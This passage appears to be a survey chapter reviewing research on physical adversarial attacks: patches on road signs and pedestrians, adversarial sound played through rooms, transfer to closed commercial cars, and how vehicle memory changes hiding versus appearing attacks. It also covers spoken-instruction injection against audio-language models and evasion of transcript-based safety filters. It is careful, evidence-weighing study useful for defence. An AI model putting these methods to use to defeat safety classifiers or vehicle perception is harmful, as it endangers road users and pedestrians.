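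The researchers also cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they used less exact crops for the abstract stickers, the US classifier gave the intended label 70% of the time and some wrong label 90% of the time. For the German classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%.

In these experiments, the classifier only had to choose a label and never had to find the sign in a scene. A gun detector or a monitor that looks for pedestrians has to find its target first.

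### Finding the sign in a whole street

Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the 2017 experiment. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The classifiers that the altered signs had fooled received a tight crop of 32 by 32 pixels, while the detectors searched the whole scene.

In their 2018 paper, Eykholt and colleagues designed a hiding attack, one that makes a detector miss a real object. They aimed it at a version of YOLO, trying to push the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the picture below the detector's threshold. They then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test transfer. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector failed to find the sign:

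| Attack and place | YOLO v2 (full access) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The paper doesn't report how many times the detector missed an ordinary sign under the same conditions, so the attack may not have caused every miss. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so 230 frames from a few seconds of video are much weaker evidence than 230 separate photographs. Faster R-CNN reported only detections with at least 80% confidence, and a lower threshold might have caught more of the signs.

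Distance matters even more, because the recordings began 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the sign, and the test vehicle described earlier needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour. To stop in time, a car at that speed would have to detect the sign from farther away than any of these recordings. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a test at more relevant distances. Researchers drove a vehicle towards a printed stop sign from 50 metres away, and the adversarial pattern fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres. A second model in the vehicle, which outlines each object, still found the sign at both distances, but the researchers had optimised the pattern only against the detector.

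Eykholt and colleagues also tried an appearing attack, which makes a model detect an object that isn't there. They put several stickers on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The team called these results preliminary. The attack was more sensitive to camera movement and the surroundings than the hiding attack was.

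The detector results are better evidence about gun detectors than the cropped-sign results, but a stop sign is an easy object to attack because it is large, flat and rigid and faces the traffic. A gun, by contrast, is small and turns as the person holding it moves.

### Newer models and printed signs

The classifiers and detectors in these early experiments were convolutional networks, which process a picture by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which divide a picture into squares and relate each square to all the others. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) adapted a patch method developed for convolutional networks to four transformers they had trained to classify whether a picture showed a person. With a patch in the picture, the models missed between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people. These were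 digital tests on pictures cropped around single objects, with patches between 30% and 60% of the picture's size. A patch that large can cover much of a person, so the result is weak evidence of how a small badge would perform in a wide camera view.

Transformer detectors may be somewhat harder to fool than convolutional ones. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), an attack that needed only the detector's scores suppressed detections 77.5% and 89.7% of the time on two convolutional detectors and 59.1% on a transformer. The study's physical part was only a small pilot.

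*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested two printed paper bars stuck on a real speed-limit sign, covering about 19% of it. The researchers photographed the sign from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres and gave the pictures to four classifiers, two of them transformers. The classifiers misread the sign in 10 of 16 cases, even though the researchers had made the pattern using other models. However, the 16 cases come from only one sign and four viewing distances.

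Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put patterns around the edges of signs, where drivers are less likely to notice them. The attack reached a success rate of 84.1% against one classifier on 265 digital pictures. The researchers then printed examples on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, either straight on or 15 degrees to the side. In these photographs, the success rate was 78.3% against the same classifier and between 43.3% and 51.7% against three others.

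The small drop from 84.1% to 78.3% comes from a comparison that favours the prints, because the researchers printed the examples that had transferred best and cropped the photographs before classifying them. Success also fell with distance, and the distances tested were short. A full-size stop sign looks as large from a little over 5 metres as an A4 print does from 1.5 metres. As with the 2017 signs, both studies concern the choice between labels.

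As in the ballot experiment, digital results can rank patches in the wrong order. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compared two types of patch meant to hide vehicles from an overhead camera. The type that did better on digital files did worse in print. On one street, it reduced the detector's confidence to 0.429 and 0.748, while the other type reduced it to between 0.197 and 0.343. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

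### Hiding a pedestrian

Average precision, the usual measure of a patch attack's success, can exaggerate the danger. The score falls when a detector misses objects or draws boxes in the wrong places. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, point out that a patch can make a detector draw a box around only the upper half of a pedestrian. The person may then count as missed, though a car would still brake. The researchers instead count an attack as successful only if at least one pedestrian in the picture has no box touching them.

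They pasted patches onto the people in digital pictures, mostly from driving datasets. These are some of their results for Faster R-CNN, with the three adversarial patches all made using a different detector:

| Patch | Average precision | Pictures with a pedestrian missed entirely |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.50 | 23.07% |
| AdvPatch | 74.70 | 31.56% |
| T-SEA | 53.39 | 26.03% |
| P³A (their own) | 27.00 | 47.46% |

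T-SEA looks much stronger than AdvPatch when measured by average precision, but it hid a pedestrian in 26% of pictures, which is less often than AdvPatch and little better than random noise. Without the noise as a control, a reader might attribute the full 26% to T-SEA.

Cao and colleagues also drove at about 7 kilometres per hour towards a person standing still with a printed patch on their chest. With P³A, the detector missed the person completely for up to 2.30 seconds at a time, in which the car travels about 4.5 metres, and the person was still undetected when the car reached them. With the other three patches, the longest miss lasted between 0.17 seconds, or a third of a metre of travel, and 0.40 seconds. A 2.30-second miss would be serious for a slow vehicle in a car park or warehouse. A faster car would need to detect the person from much farther away, and the researchers concentrated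 on close range.

That test used one person in one pose. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high success rates from 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, so readers can see where an attack fails. Even 20 trials leave some doubt, since an attack with a true success rate of 86% would succeed in all 20 about 5% of the time.

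Bagley, Meakin and colleagues controlled the conditions more tightly in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025). They set up life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory and showed each patch on a screen to keep position, size and angle the same across patches. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away and up to 45 degrees to either side, with a blank screen and random noise as controls.

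The patches generally became less effective with distance, but the results varied erratically, with large jumps that the researchers could not fully explain. When real people wore the patches, the attack failed under most shifts and rotations of the patch. Premise 2, that the effect lasts across the conditions of real use, is therefore better supported for a fixed sign on a straight road than for a person who walks and turns.

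Bagley and colleagues made their patches with YOLO v2 and also tested them on other detectors. Some of the patches transferred well digitally, but the researchers wrote that the physical results "were not good enough to be reported". Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, describe their physical success rates as high, but they give only example pictures for those tests and report digital scores for three detectors. If researchers tend to leave out weak physical results, the published rates overstate how well a printed patch works on a detector the attacker can't inspect.

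## Adversarial sound played through the air

A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone alter a sound much as a printer, the lighting and a camera alter a picture. Most experiments on adversarial sound target speech recognisers, models that turn a recording into text. Although these models are not safety classifiers, a filter that screens their transcripts can miss a threat if the transcript is wrong.

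### From loudspeaker to microphone

Digital audio is a list of numbers, or samples, each recording the air pressure at one instant. Many speech models receive 16,000 samples per second, so sound travels only about 2 centimetres between one sample and the next. Some of it goes straight to the microphone, and the rest bounces off walls and furniture and arrives later and weaker. A room impulse response describes this behaviour. It is the recording a microphone would make if somebody played one very short click in the room. The usual model of capture is:

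y = h ∗ x + n

Here x is the sound played, h is the room impulse response, n is background noise, y is the recording and ∗ denotes convolution. Each sample of x produces a copy of h scaled by the size of that sample, and the microphone records the sum of the overlapping copies.

Take a sound of three samples, 8, 0 and −4, and a room response of 1, ½ and ¼. The direct sound arrives at full strength, an echo follows one step later at half strength, and another follows a step after that at a quarter:

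| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sound | 8 | 0 | −4 | | |
| First echo | | 4 | 0 | −2 | |
| Second echo | | | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Recording, before noise | 8 | 4 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

The silence at step 2 has become a 4, and the sound now lasts five steps. In a room that echoes for half a second, h contains about 8,000 numbers.

The same sum applies to a small adversarial change. If an attacker adds 1, −1 and 1 to the three samples, the change reaches the microphone as 1, −½, ¾, ¼ and ¼, which is no longer the pattern the attacker optimised. An attacker who knows h can allow for this, and one who doesn't can use expectation over transformation (EOT) with a collection of room responses in place of rotations and lighting.

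The loudspeaker and the microphone have impulse responses too, and each boosts some frequencies and weakens others. This can matter a lot even without an attacker. Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Impact of Microphone Array Mismatches to Learning-based Replay Speech Detection*, tested a detector meant to stop people from fooling a voice-controlled device with a recording. Using speech from a single room, they trained the detector on one microphone and tested it on a microphone in a different device, where it did no better than guessing. After training on about ten minutes of recordings from the new device, it performed as well as a detector trained only on that device.

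As the microphone moves away, the direct sound weakens more than the echoes do, so echoes and noise make up more of the recording. Many phones then use software to suppress background noise, which a faint adversarial sound may resemble. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, explains that compression and lost data in a phone call can also remove part of an adversarial change. These later changes depend on the sound itself, so no fixed h can represent them.

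### From files to rooms

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser whose internals they could inspect. They chose ten wrong transcripts for each of 100 recordings. In every case, they could make DeepSpeech output the chosen words exactly by adding a sound to the recording. The added sound was on average 31 decibels below the recording, so its peaks were about one thirty-fifth as high.

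Carlini and Wagner fed their adversarial recordings to the model as files, and the attack stopped working when they played the recordings through the air. Even random noise too faint to affect the recognition of ordinary speech defeated it. They could make examples that survived MP3 compression, but the added sound then had to be about 15 decibels stronger, or between five and six times the amplitude. Printed patterns involve a similar tradeoff between surviving distortion and being hard to notice.

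They also made DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence, which took a fainter added sound than making it output a particular phrase. A filter that reads transcripts would miss that speech. This result, too, was shown only for audio files, not for sound played through the air.

Later in 2018, Yakura and Sakuma, in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, got targeted examples to work on DeepSpeech in a real room. They applied EOT with 615 room impulse responses from public databases, simulated background noise, and limited the added sound to frequencies that ordinary equipment reproduces. They hid three phrases, "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google", in two four-second music clips. In a meeting room, with the microphone about half a metre from the loudspeaker, all six combinations worked in ten plays out of ten. They did so again when the researchers broadcast them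 to a portable FM radio in the room.

The 100% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because Yakura and Sakuma played hundreds of candidates for each combination and reported the quietest one that had never failed. They played each example only 20 times, so luck may also have contributed, as it may have in the 20 trials of the pedestrian patches. The added sound was also much stronger than Carlini and Wagner's, ranging from about a fifth of the music's strength to almost equal to it.

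The room responses helped mainly by making the attack quieter. The researchers could still get "hello world" recognised without them, but the added sound had to be about one and a half times as strong as the music, compared with a quarter to a third as strong when they were used.

Yakura and Sakuma asked 25 people to listen to each of the six examples. Between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, but nobody heard the hidden phrase, and some compared the sound to a bad phone connection. Bystanders may therefore notice such an attack without recognising it as one.

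Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried full sentences and many more rooms. All the rooms were simulated, and the researchers acknowledged that their examples "do not play fully over-the-air". They optimised the examples over 1,000 rooms and tested them in 100 others drawn from the same distribution. Carlini and Wagner's attack never worked in these rooms. The new examples produced exactly the intended sentence about 63% of the time, or 65% with a slightly stronger added sound. Some could be made harder to hear, and those succeeded about 50% of the time, but listeners still reported noise in 83% of cases, compared with 6% for clean speech.

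| Experiment | Where the sound travelled | Distance | Intended output | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Nowhere (digital file) | None | 1,000 pairs of recording and transcript | 100%, lost in air |
| Yakura and Sakuma | One real meeting room | About 0.5 metres | Three phrases of two or three words | 100% for the selected examples |
| Qin and colleagues | 100 simulated rooms | Varied in simulation | Full sentences, 100 recordings | 63% to 65% |

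The simulated rooms also made ordinary speech harder to recognise. The word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken) was 4.5% for clean speech on files and 15.4% in the simulated rooms, though the second figure comes from a smaller set of recordings. Abdullah and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic, at least about rooms, in writing that the distortions that break adversarial sound have a negligible effect on ordinary speech. A transcript filter tested only on clean files would probably miss words in a kitchen even without an attack.

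Evidence from a real room and a real radio therefore shows that Premise 1, that an adversarial effect can survive capture, holds for sound. Premise 2, that the effect lasts across the conditions of use, has weaker support. In Abdullah and colleagues' survey, no optimisation-based attack had been shown to work through the air beyond about 2 metres. They put the longest distance across an average American bedroom at 20 feet, or 6 metres. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) cites later work that reached 6 metres, even without a line of sight between loudspeaker and microphone. That would cover the bedroom, but a maximum distance is little evidence of how often an attack would work there, or with the television on.

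### The dispute over transfer

All three experiments in the table were white-box. An attacker who can't inspect a speech recogniser may have to rely on transfer, and researchers have disagreed about whether it works for speech.

Abdullah and colleagues argued that optimisation-based attacks almost never transfer from one speech recognition model to another. They trained several copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training. They then took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and made 17,243 adversarial examples aimed at 11 phrases, such as "turn off all the cameras". None of them made another copy output the intended phrase. Giving the copies the same seed didn't help, because the graphics chips used in training also introduce randomness. A second attack method produced 239,968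 examples, and none transferred.

The test behind these striking numbers was demanding, because a speech recogniser has to output the exact series of letters or words the attacker chose, while an image classifier only has to output one wrong label. Abdullah and colleagues also tried an easier target, the transcript the model ranked second. For a recording of "Mary had a little lamb", that might be "Mary belittled a lamb". With this target, 6.5% of the fainter examples and 40% of the stronger ones transferred. With the third-ranked transcript, the figures were 3% and 31%.

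According to an analysis cited in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022), large vocabularies and recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, also hinder transfer. Many newer recognisers, unlike DeepSpeech, are not recurrent.

Abdullah himself helped to write the most direct answer to the survey. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, studied models that first learn from unlabelled speech by predicting hidden parts of the recording, a method called self-supervised learning. They made 85 adversarial examples with a few such models and tried them on 12 others:

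| Models tested | Number | Success with the intended words |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, similar training speech | 6 | 50% to 81% |
| Self-supervised, different training speech | 2 | 20% to 22% |
| No self-supervised training | 4 | 6% to 8% |

These percentages are not directly comparable with the zeros in the survey, because Olivier and colleagues gave credit for each intended word. A 50% score could mean that every sentence came out half right, and the survey would have counted all of those sentences as failures. The difference between the rows is still large. Olivier and colleagues suggest that training different models to predict the sound itself leads them to learn the same features, while models trained only to transcribe can each learn different ones.

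Abdullah and colleagues had also noted an exception, an earlier attack that transferred from an open-source recogniser to a product of the Chinese company iFlytek. They suspected that iFlytek had fine-tuned the open-source model, or trained it further on the company's own data. If so, attacks might often transfer from a public model to private versions of it.

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial examples made with a public speech model also fool fine-tuned versions of it. They used four public models, fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, and never queried the fine-tuned versions when making the examples. The attack raised the fine-tuned models' word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% on average. It was untargeted, so any wrong words counted as a success. A company that fine-tunes a public recogniser and keeps the result private can't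 assume that secrecy protects the model.

Whether an untargeted attack matters depends on what the recogniser is for. Carlini and Wagner thought such attacks on speech were usually uninteresting, because a misspelt word does little to help someone who wants a voice assistant to obey a hidden command. Someone trying to get a spoken threat past a transcript filter has an easier task, because any errors will do as long as they remove the words the filter searches for and listeners can still understand the threat. The survey's zeros are therefore less reassuring for safety classifiers than they first appear. However, a filter could flag garbled transcripts for review.

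Olivier and colleagues and Nafez and colleagues tested transfer with digital files, using added sounds about 30 and at least 27 decibels below the speech, respectively. Yakura and Sakuma's examples needed added sounds no more than about 13 decibels below the music to work every time at half a metre. Faint changes that transfer as digital files might not work when played in a room. There is some evidence that an attack can both transfer and work through the air. The survey lists Devil's Whisper, which worked at up to 2 metres on speech systems whose internals the attackers could not see. The attackers could query those systems, however, which someone facing an unknown filter may be unable to do.

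### Models that listen and answer

Audio-language models take sound as input and reply in words, so they can judge a recording without transcribing it first. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how robust five of these models were when unwanted audio was added. The added audio was spoken instructions, biased remarks, speech meant to distort a judgement the model had to make, or everyday noises such as running water.

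No model did well on every test. GPT-4o's audio version was almost unaffected by the biased remarks but was among the worst at ignoring spoken instructions, a test on which the best and worst models differed by more than 90 percentage points. The judgement test is the closest to a safety classifier's work, because the models had to rate the emotion or sound quality of a recording. Phi-4-multimodal was the most resistant when rating emotion, but its score on the researchers' index differed more than eightfold between the two tasks.

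Hou and colleagues inserted the extra audio into files, so their study can't show how playing it in a room would change the results. Plain spoken instructions would probably remain more effective in a room than finely tuned noise, since people and models already understand speech across a room. If so, file tests would predict the effect of this kind of interference in a room better than they did for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

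### How sound differs from vision

Many distortions have counterparts in the two media:

| Sound | Vision |
|---|---|
| Echoes mix each moment with earlier ones | Blur mixes each point with its neighbours |
| Loudspeakers and microphones favour some frequencies | Printers and cameras change colours |
| Background noise | Sensor noise and glare |
| Noise suppression and audio compression | Image processing and JPEG compression |
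| Distance makes a sound fainter | Distance makes a pattern smaller |

Echoes in a room and blur in an image are mathematically similar, because both are convolutions. Distance affects sounds and images less similarly. A printed pattern loses fine detail as the camera moves back, but a microphone takes the same number of samples per second at any distance. An adversarial sound therefore keeps its timing, and is lost mainly when noise and echoes mask it.

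A microphone picks up sound from most directions, including from round a corner, whereas a camera captures only what is in front of it, and somebody can turn it away or block its view of a patch. Devices with several microphones can favour one direction, but this usually weakens other sounds without shutting them out. Software can't crop out an unwanted sound as it can crop a picture, because each audio sample is the sum of everything audible at that instant. Yakura and Sakuma point out that one broadcast could reach many phones at once, whereas a printed pattern has to be in front of each camera.

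Sound also has a disadvantage for the attacker because it lasts only seconds, while a sticker stays in place. In the experiments in real or simulated rooms, the researchers prepared the whole clip, including the speech or music, before playing it. That resembles someone playing a finished recording to their own phone. Hiding what a person says live is harder because the attacker doesn't know the exact waveform in advance and would need an added sound that works with almost any speech.

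## From a misread frame to a failure of the whole system

An attacker targeting a commercial car faces two obstacles that most of the experiments so far left out. The car's software is closed, so the attacker has to rely on transfer (premise 3). The software also acts on many frames, so a wrong label on some of them may change nothing (premise 4). In 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested both obstacles at once by showing altered road signs to commercial cars (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*).

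### Three published attacks on four cars

The researchers tested four car models from leading US brands. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five models, one of which they had not tested. They used a stop sign, a 25 mph speed limit sign, and three published hiding attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. These were the only hiding attacks that had already transferred, on physical signs, to detection models the attackers could not inspect, so they seemed the most likely to work on a closed product.

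The researchers prepared each attack on two open detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, as substitutes for the cars' own software. Three attacks and two substitutes make six altered versions of each sign, so four cars and two signs would give 48 combinations. They tested 30, presumably because not every car recognises both signs. They ran each combination three times, outdoors on sunny afternoons, and counted a run as a success if the car failed to display the sign to the driver.

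Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two, both on the same car, worked in all three runs. The average success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. The two averages measure slightly different things, since the 51.6% comes from counting frames in which a detector missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues looked at what the finished product displayed.

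The 6.7% success rate is a poor guide to any single car. If every run had a 6.7% chance of success, three successes in a row would occur in about one in 3,400 combinations of car and pattern, but this study found two in 30. Success evidently depended on the particular car and pattern. Three runs are too few to establish a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, but the vulnerable car clearly faced a different level of risk from the others. An earlier paper had reported that one of these attacks worked on a commercial car, but Wang and colleagues found that this result did not generalise to the cars they tested.

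Premise 3 is therefore true for some pairs of attack and product but false for most of the pairs in this study. An attacker can't tell from the substitute model which pairs will work. With a car, unlike a security camera, they could find out by renting the same kind of car and watching its dashboard.

### One correct detection can be enough

The cars' memory of signs they had already recognised may be part of the explanation. The researchers showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid the sign and waited a minute. They found that the software stored the sign's type and position until the car had passed that position. Three of the four cars had this kind of memory.

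Such a memory makes sense even without an attacker, because a lorry may block the view of a sign just before a junction and the driver still has to obey it. But the memory also changes what an attacker has to achieve. A hiding attack fails if the car recognises the sign at any point on the approach, even if the pattern works from then on. An appearing attack needs to work only once, because the car then stores a sign that doesn't exist.

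The 28 failures could have come from poor transfer, from the memory, or from both. The dashboard could show the same correct sign whether a pattern never fooled the car's detector or fooled it in nine frames out of ten. Wang and colleagues therefore call the memory only one potential major factor. The cause matters when applying the result elsewhere, because a product without a memory would lack whatever protection the memory gave.

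### Two measures for the same success rate

To calculate the effect of the memory, Wang and colleagues divided the approach to a sign into segments. Each is as long as the distance the car travels in the shortest time it needs to detect and store a sign. Let m be the number of segments, and let x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₘ be the attack's chances of success in each. If the segments are independent of one another, the chances of success against the whole system are:

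Hiding: x₁ × x₂ × … × xₘ

Appearing: 1 − (1 − x₁) × (1 − x₂) × … × (1 − xₘ)

The first line is the chance of succeeding in every segment. In the second, the product is the chance of failing in every segment, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one success. If the attack has the same chance x everywhere, the formulas shorten to xᵐ and 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. For an attack that works half the time in each segment, they give:

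| Segments | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With five segments, the success rates of the two kinds of attack differ by almost 94 percentage points, although both would score 50% in a test of single frames.

Speed also affects an attack's chance of success, because a faster car covers more ground in the time its software takes to store a sign. Suppose a sign is visible for 50 metres and the software needs one second to store it (both figures are invented). The approach has five segments at 10 metres per second and two at 25. At the higher speed, the chance of hiding the sign rises from 3.1% to 25%, while the chance of making a false one appear falls from 96.9% to 75%.

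The gap widens because real attacks work better at some distances than at others. In an example from the researchers' presentation, an attack never works in the first of two segments and always works in the second. Its average success rate is 50%, but it always fails as a hiding attack and always succeeds as an appearing attack. For a given average, spreading success evenly over the approach gives a hiding attack its best result and an appearing attack its worst.

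One white-box hiding attack succeeded in 56.8% of frames, but only 6.6% of the time once Wang and colleagues accounted for the system's memory. That is close to the 5.9% (0.568⁵) the formula would give if the attack had worked equally well in each of five segments. Wang and colleagues calculated the 6.6% from measured detection rates rather than testing the attack on a car. Because the attack was white-box, poor transfer can't explain the drop.

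Some published improvements look less useful under the same calculation. The researchers found that some refinements raised an attack's success rate against the detector by more than 20 percentage points but against the system by only about one point. They also found that frame-by-frame scores could make a paper's hiding attack look easier than its appearing attack, even though the hiding attack was much harder at system level.

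### When segments succeed or fail together

The formulas multiply probabilities, which is valid only if success in one segment is independent of success in the next. On a real road, the segments of a single approach share the same sun, camera, print and car. If glare washes out the pattern in one segment, it may wash it out all the way to the junction.

Take an invented attack over five segments. On half of all approaches the light suits it, and it works in each segment with a probability of 90%. On the other half, the probability is 10%. Its average is still 50%, but the results at system level are quite different from those in the table above:

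| How the segments are related | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Partly linked, as in this example | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| Always succeed or fail together | 50% | 50% |

When the segments are completely linked, the whole approach amounts to a single trial and the gap disappears. Hiding can never be easier than appearing at the same per-segment rates, since an attack that succeeds in every segment has also succeeded in at least one. But the size of the gap depends on how strongly the segments are linked, and anyone who assumes independence may greatly underestimate the risk of a hiding attack, which in this example is more than nine times the calculated figure.

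Success in one segment can also make success in another less likely. A pattern might work either from far away or close up, depending on the light, but never both on the same approach. Hiding would then always fail, a worse result for the attacker than independence predicts. Only complete approaches, repeated under different conditions, can show which kind of link dominates. The 30 combinations can't show this because the dashboard doesn't show what the detector found in each segment.

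### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A car can show the wrong sign on its dashboard and still act correctly. Two years earlier, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, by several of the same researchers, examined whether such errors change how the car drives. As described above, published attacks that often fooled the detectors never made the researchers' car run a stop sign at common speeds.

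The researchers filmed printed signs from the road, from 45 metres down to 4 metres away, and measured how often each detector found them in each of nine distance ranges. A simulated car then drove towards a simulated stop sign. If an attack had fooled the detector in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulator discarded the sign at random 60% of the time at that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, which follows an object from frame to frame, and then to the software that plans the route and operates the brakes.

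The researchers then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances at which the car has to decide whether to brake. They printed and filmed the new signs and ran the simulation again, with ten runs at each speed:

| Attack and detector | Success against the detector, original and redesigned | Speed | Stop signs run, original and redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLO v2 | 71.2%, 87.8% | 25 mph | 0%, 100% |
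| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3%, 70.4% | 25 mph | 0%, 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3%, 70.4% | 30 mph | 0%, 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0%, 62.3% | 25 mph | 0%, 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0%, 62.3% | 30 mph | 0%, 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0%, 62.3% | 35 mph | 0%, 100% |

RP₂ is the method of Eykholt and colleagues, and the 10% comes from a variant with an extra adjustment. Success against the detectors rose by 17 to 21 percentage points, while the share of stop signs the car ran rose by about 70 points on average. The original attacks' complete failure was therefore weak evidence that the car was safe. It showed mainly that nobody had designed them for the distances that mattered. The original RP₂ succeeded more often, on average, against its detector than the redesigned attack did against YOLO v5, yet it never made the car run the sign.

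The results differ with speed because a faster car needs more distance to stop. At 35 mph the car needs about 20 metres, so the detector must recognise the sign while it is still small in the picture and easier to hide. At 25 mph the car can start braking closer to the sign, when the detector gets a clearer image of it.

Later stages of the system also affected the outcome. The researchers varied how many consecutive frames the tracker needed before it accepted an object, how many it could go without a detection before it dropped one, and how hard the car could brake. At 35 mph with gentle braking, an original attack made the car run the sign in 20% of runs under one tracker's settings and 50% under another's. With hard braking, the same attack never succeeded under any of the three settings tested, even though the detector was unchanged. The redesigned attack succeeded in about 98% of runs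 across all the settings.

This simulation also wrongly treats frames as independent, because it discarded detections at random. One of the trackers drops a sign after six missed frames in a row, and another after 40. If an attack fools the detector in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of six misses in a row is 53%, but the chance of 40 in a row is only 1.5%. In real video, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so long runs of misses are more common than in the simulation. Long runs of correct detections are more common too, which helps the tracker to accept the sign in the first place. The simulation could therefore overstate or understate the attack's success, depending on the tracker.

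The finding that older attacks had no effect also applied only to stop signs. The more serious result is that an older attack on pedestrian detection did cause failures at system level. The researchers took a published adversarial T-shirt and pasted it digitally onto people in videos they had filmed. The original shirt led to a simulated collision with the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. The redesigned shirt raised that to about 82%. All of these attacks were white-box, so they are evidence for premise 4 but not premise 3.

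### False signs on commercial cars

The formulas predict that appearing attacks should work much better than hiding attacks against a car with a memory, but Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks in their car experiments. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of appearing attacks on two commercial cars. The team used an image generator to make pictures that resemble advertisements or street art but that a detector labels as road signs.

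They drove each car past a picture ten times in each scenario, with the picture either in front of the car or off to the side. After every pass they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so one success could not count twice. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of passes. The tests took place on one sunny afternoon, and the paper gives no breakdown by car or position. Still, the researchers had no access to the cars' software, so the result is much stronger evidence for premise 3 than the two successes in 30.

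This result isn't a clean test of the formulas, because the attack was also new. In digital tests on eight detectors, the new attack succeeded 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for an older appearing attack. The older attack worked 98.6% of the time on the detector used to make it, but less than 5% of the time on most of the others. Better transfer between detectors could alone explain much of the 97%. A fair comparison would run hiding and appearing attacks of similar strength on the same car.

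When Ma and colleagues asked 121 people about these pictures, only 21% thought the picture contained a real sign, so most people would not share the car's mistake. People would not necessarily overlook the picture either, because only 41% thought it likely to appear in daily life.

In a driving simulator, the new attack made the car stop for a false stop sign in all ten runs. Three older versions never did. At least one of them fooled the detector, but only within about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision. The new attack worked from as far as 30 metres. One success is therefore enough for an appearing attack only if the system still has time to react. A calculation that includes the last few metres before the sign will overstate the danger.

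Real cars have also acted wrongly in tests that needed no optimised pattern. In February 2020 the security company McAfee put a strip of electrical tape on a 35 mph sign. A Tesla read it as 85 and its cruise control began to speed up, according to Beene (2020), in *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test*. The researcher at the wheel slowed the car safely, and McAfee said the problem was not a serious risk to motorists. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* adds that the test cars dated from 2016 and used a camera system that Tesla had since abandoned. The test still shows that a single misread sign can be enough to make a commercial car accelerate.

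In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues made a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the middle of a road by briefly inserting a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard. They give a duration of 125 milliseconds. A WIRED article, reposted by Ben-Gurion University as *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, reports that 0.42 seconds was enough to fool the car reliably. A car at 30 mph travels less than 6 metres in that time. The system failed by treating a brief, flat picture as a sign that the car had to obey. The detector was hardly wrong, since the billboard did show a stop sign.

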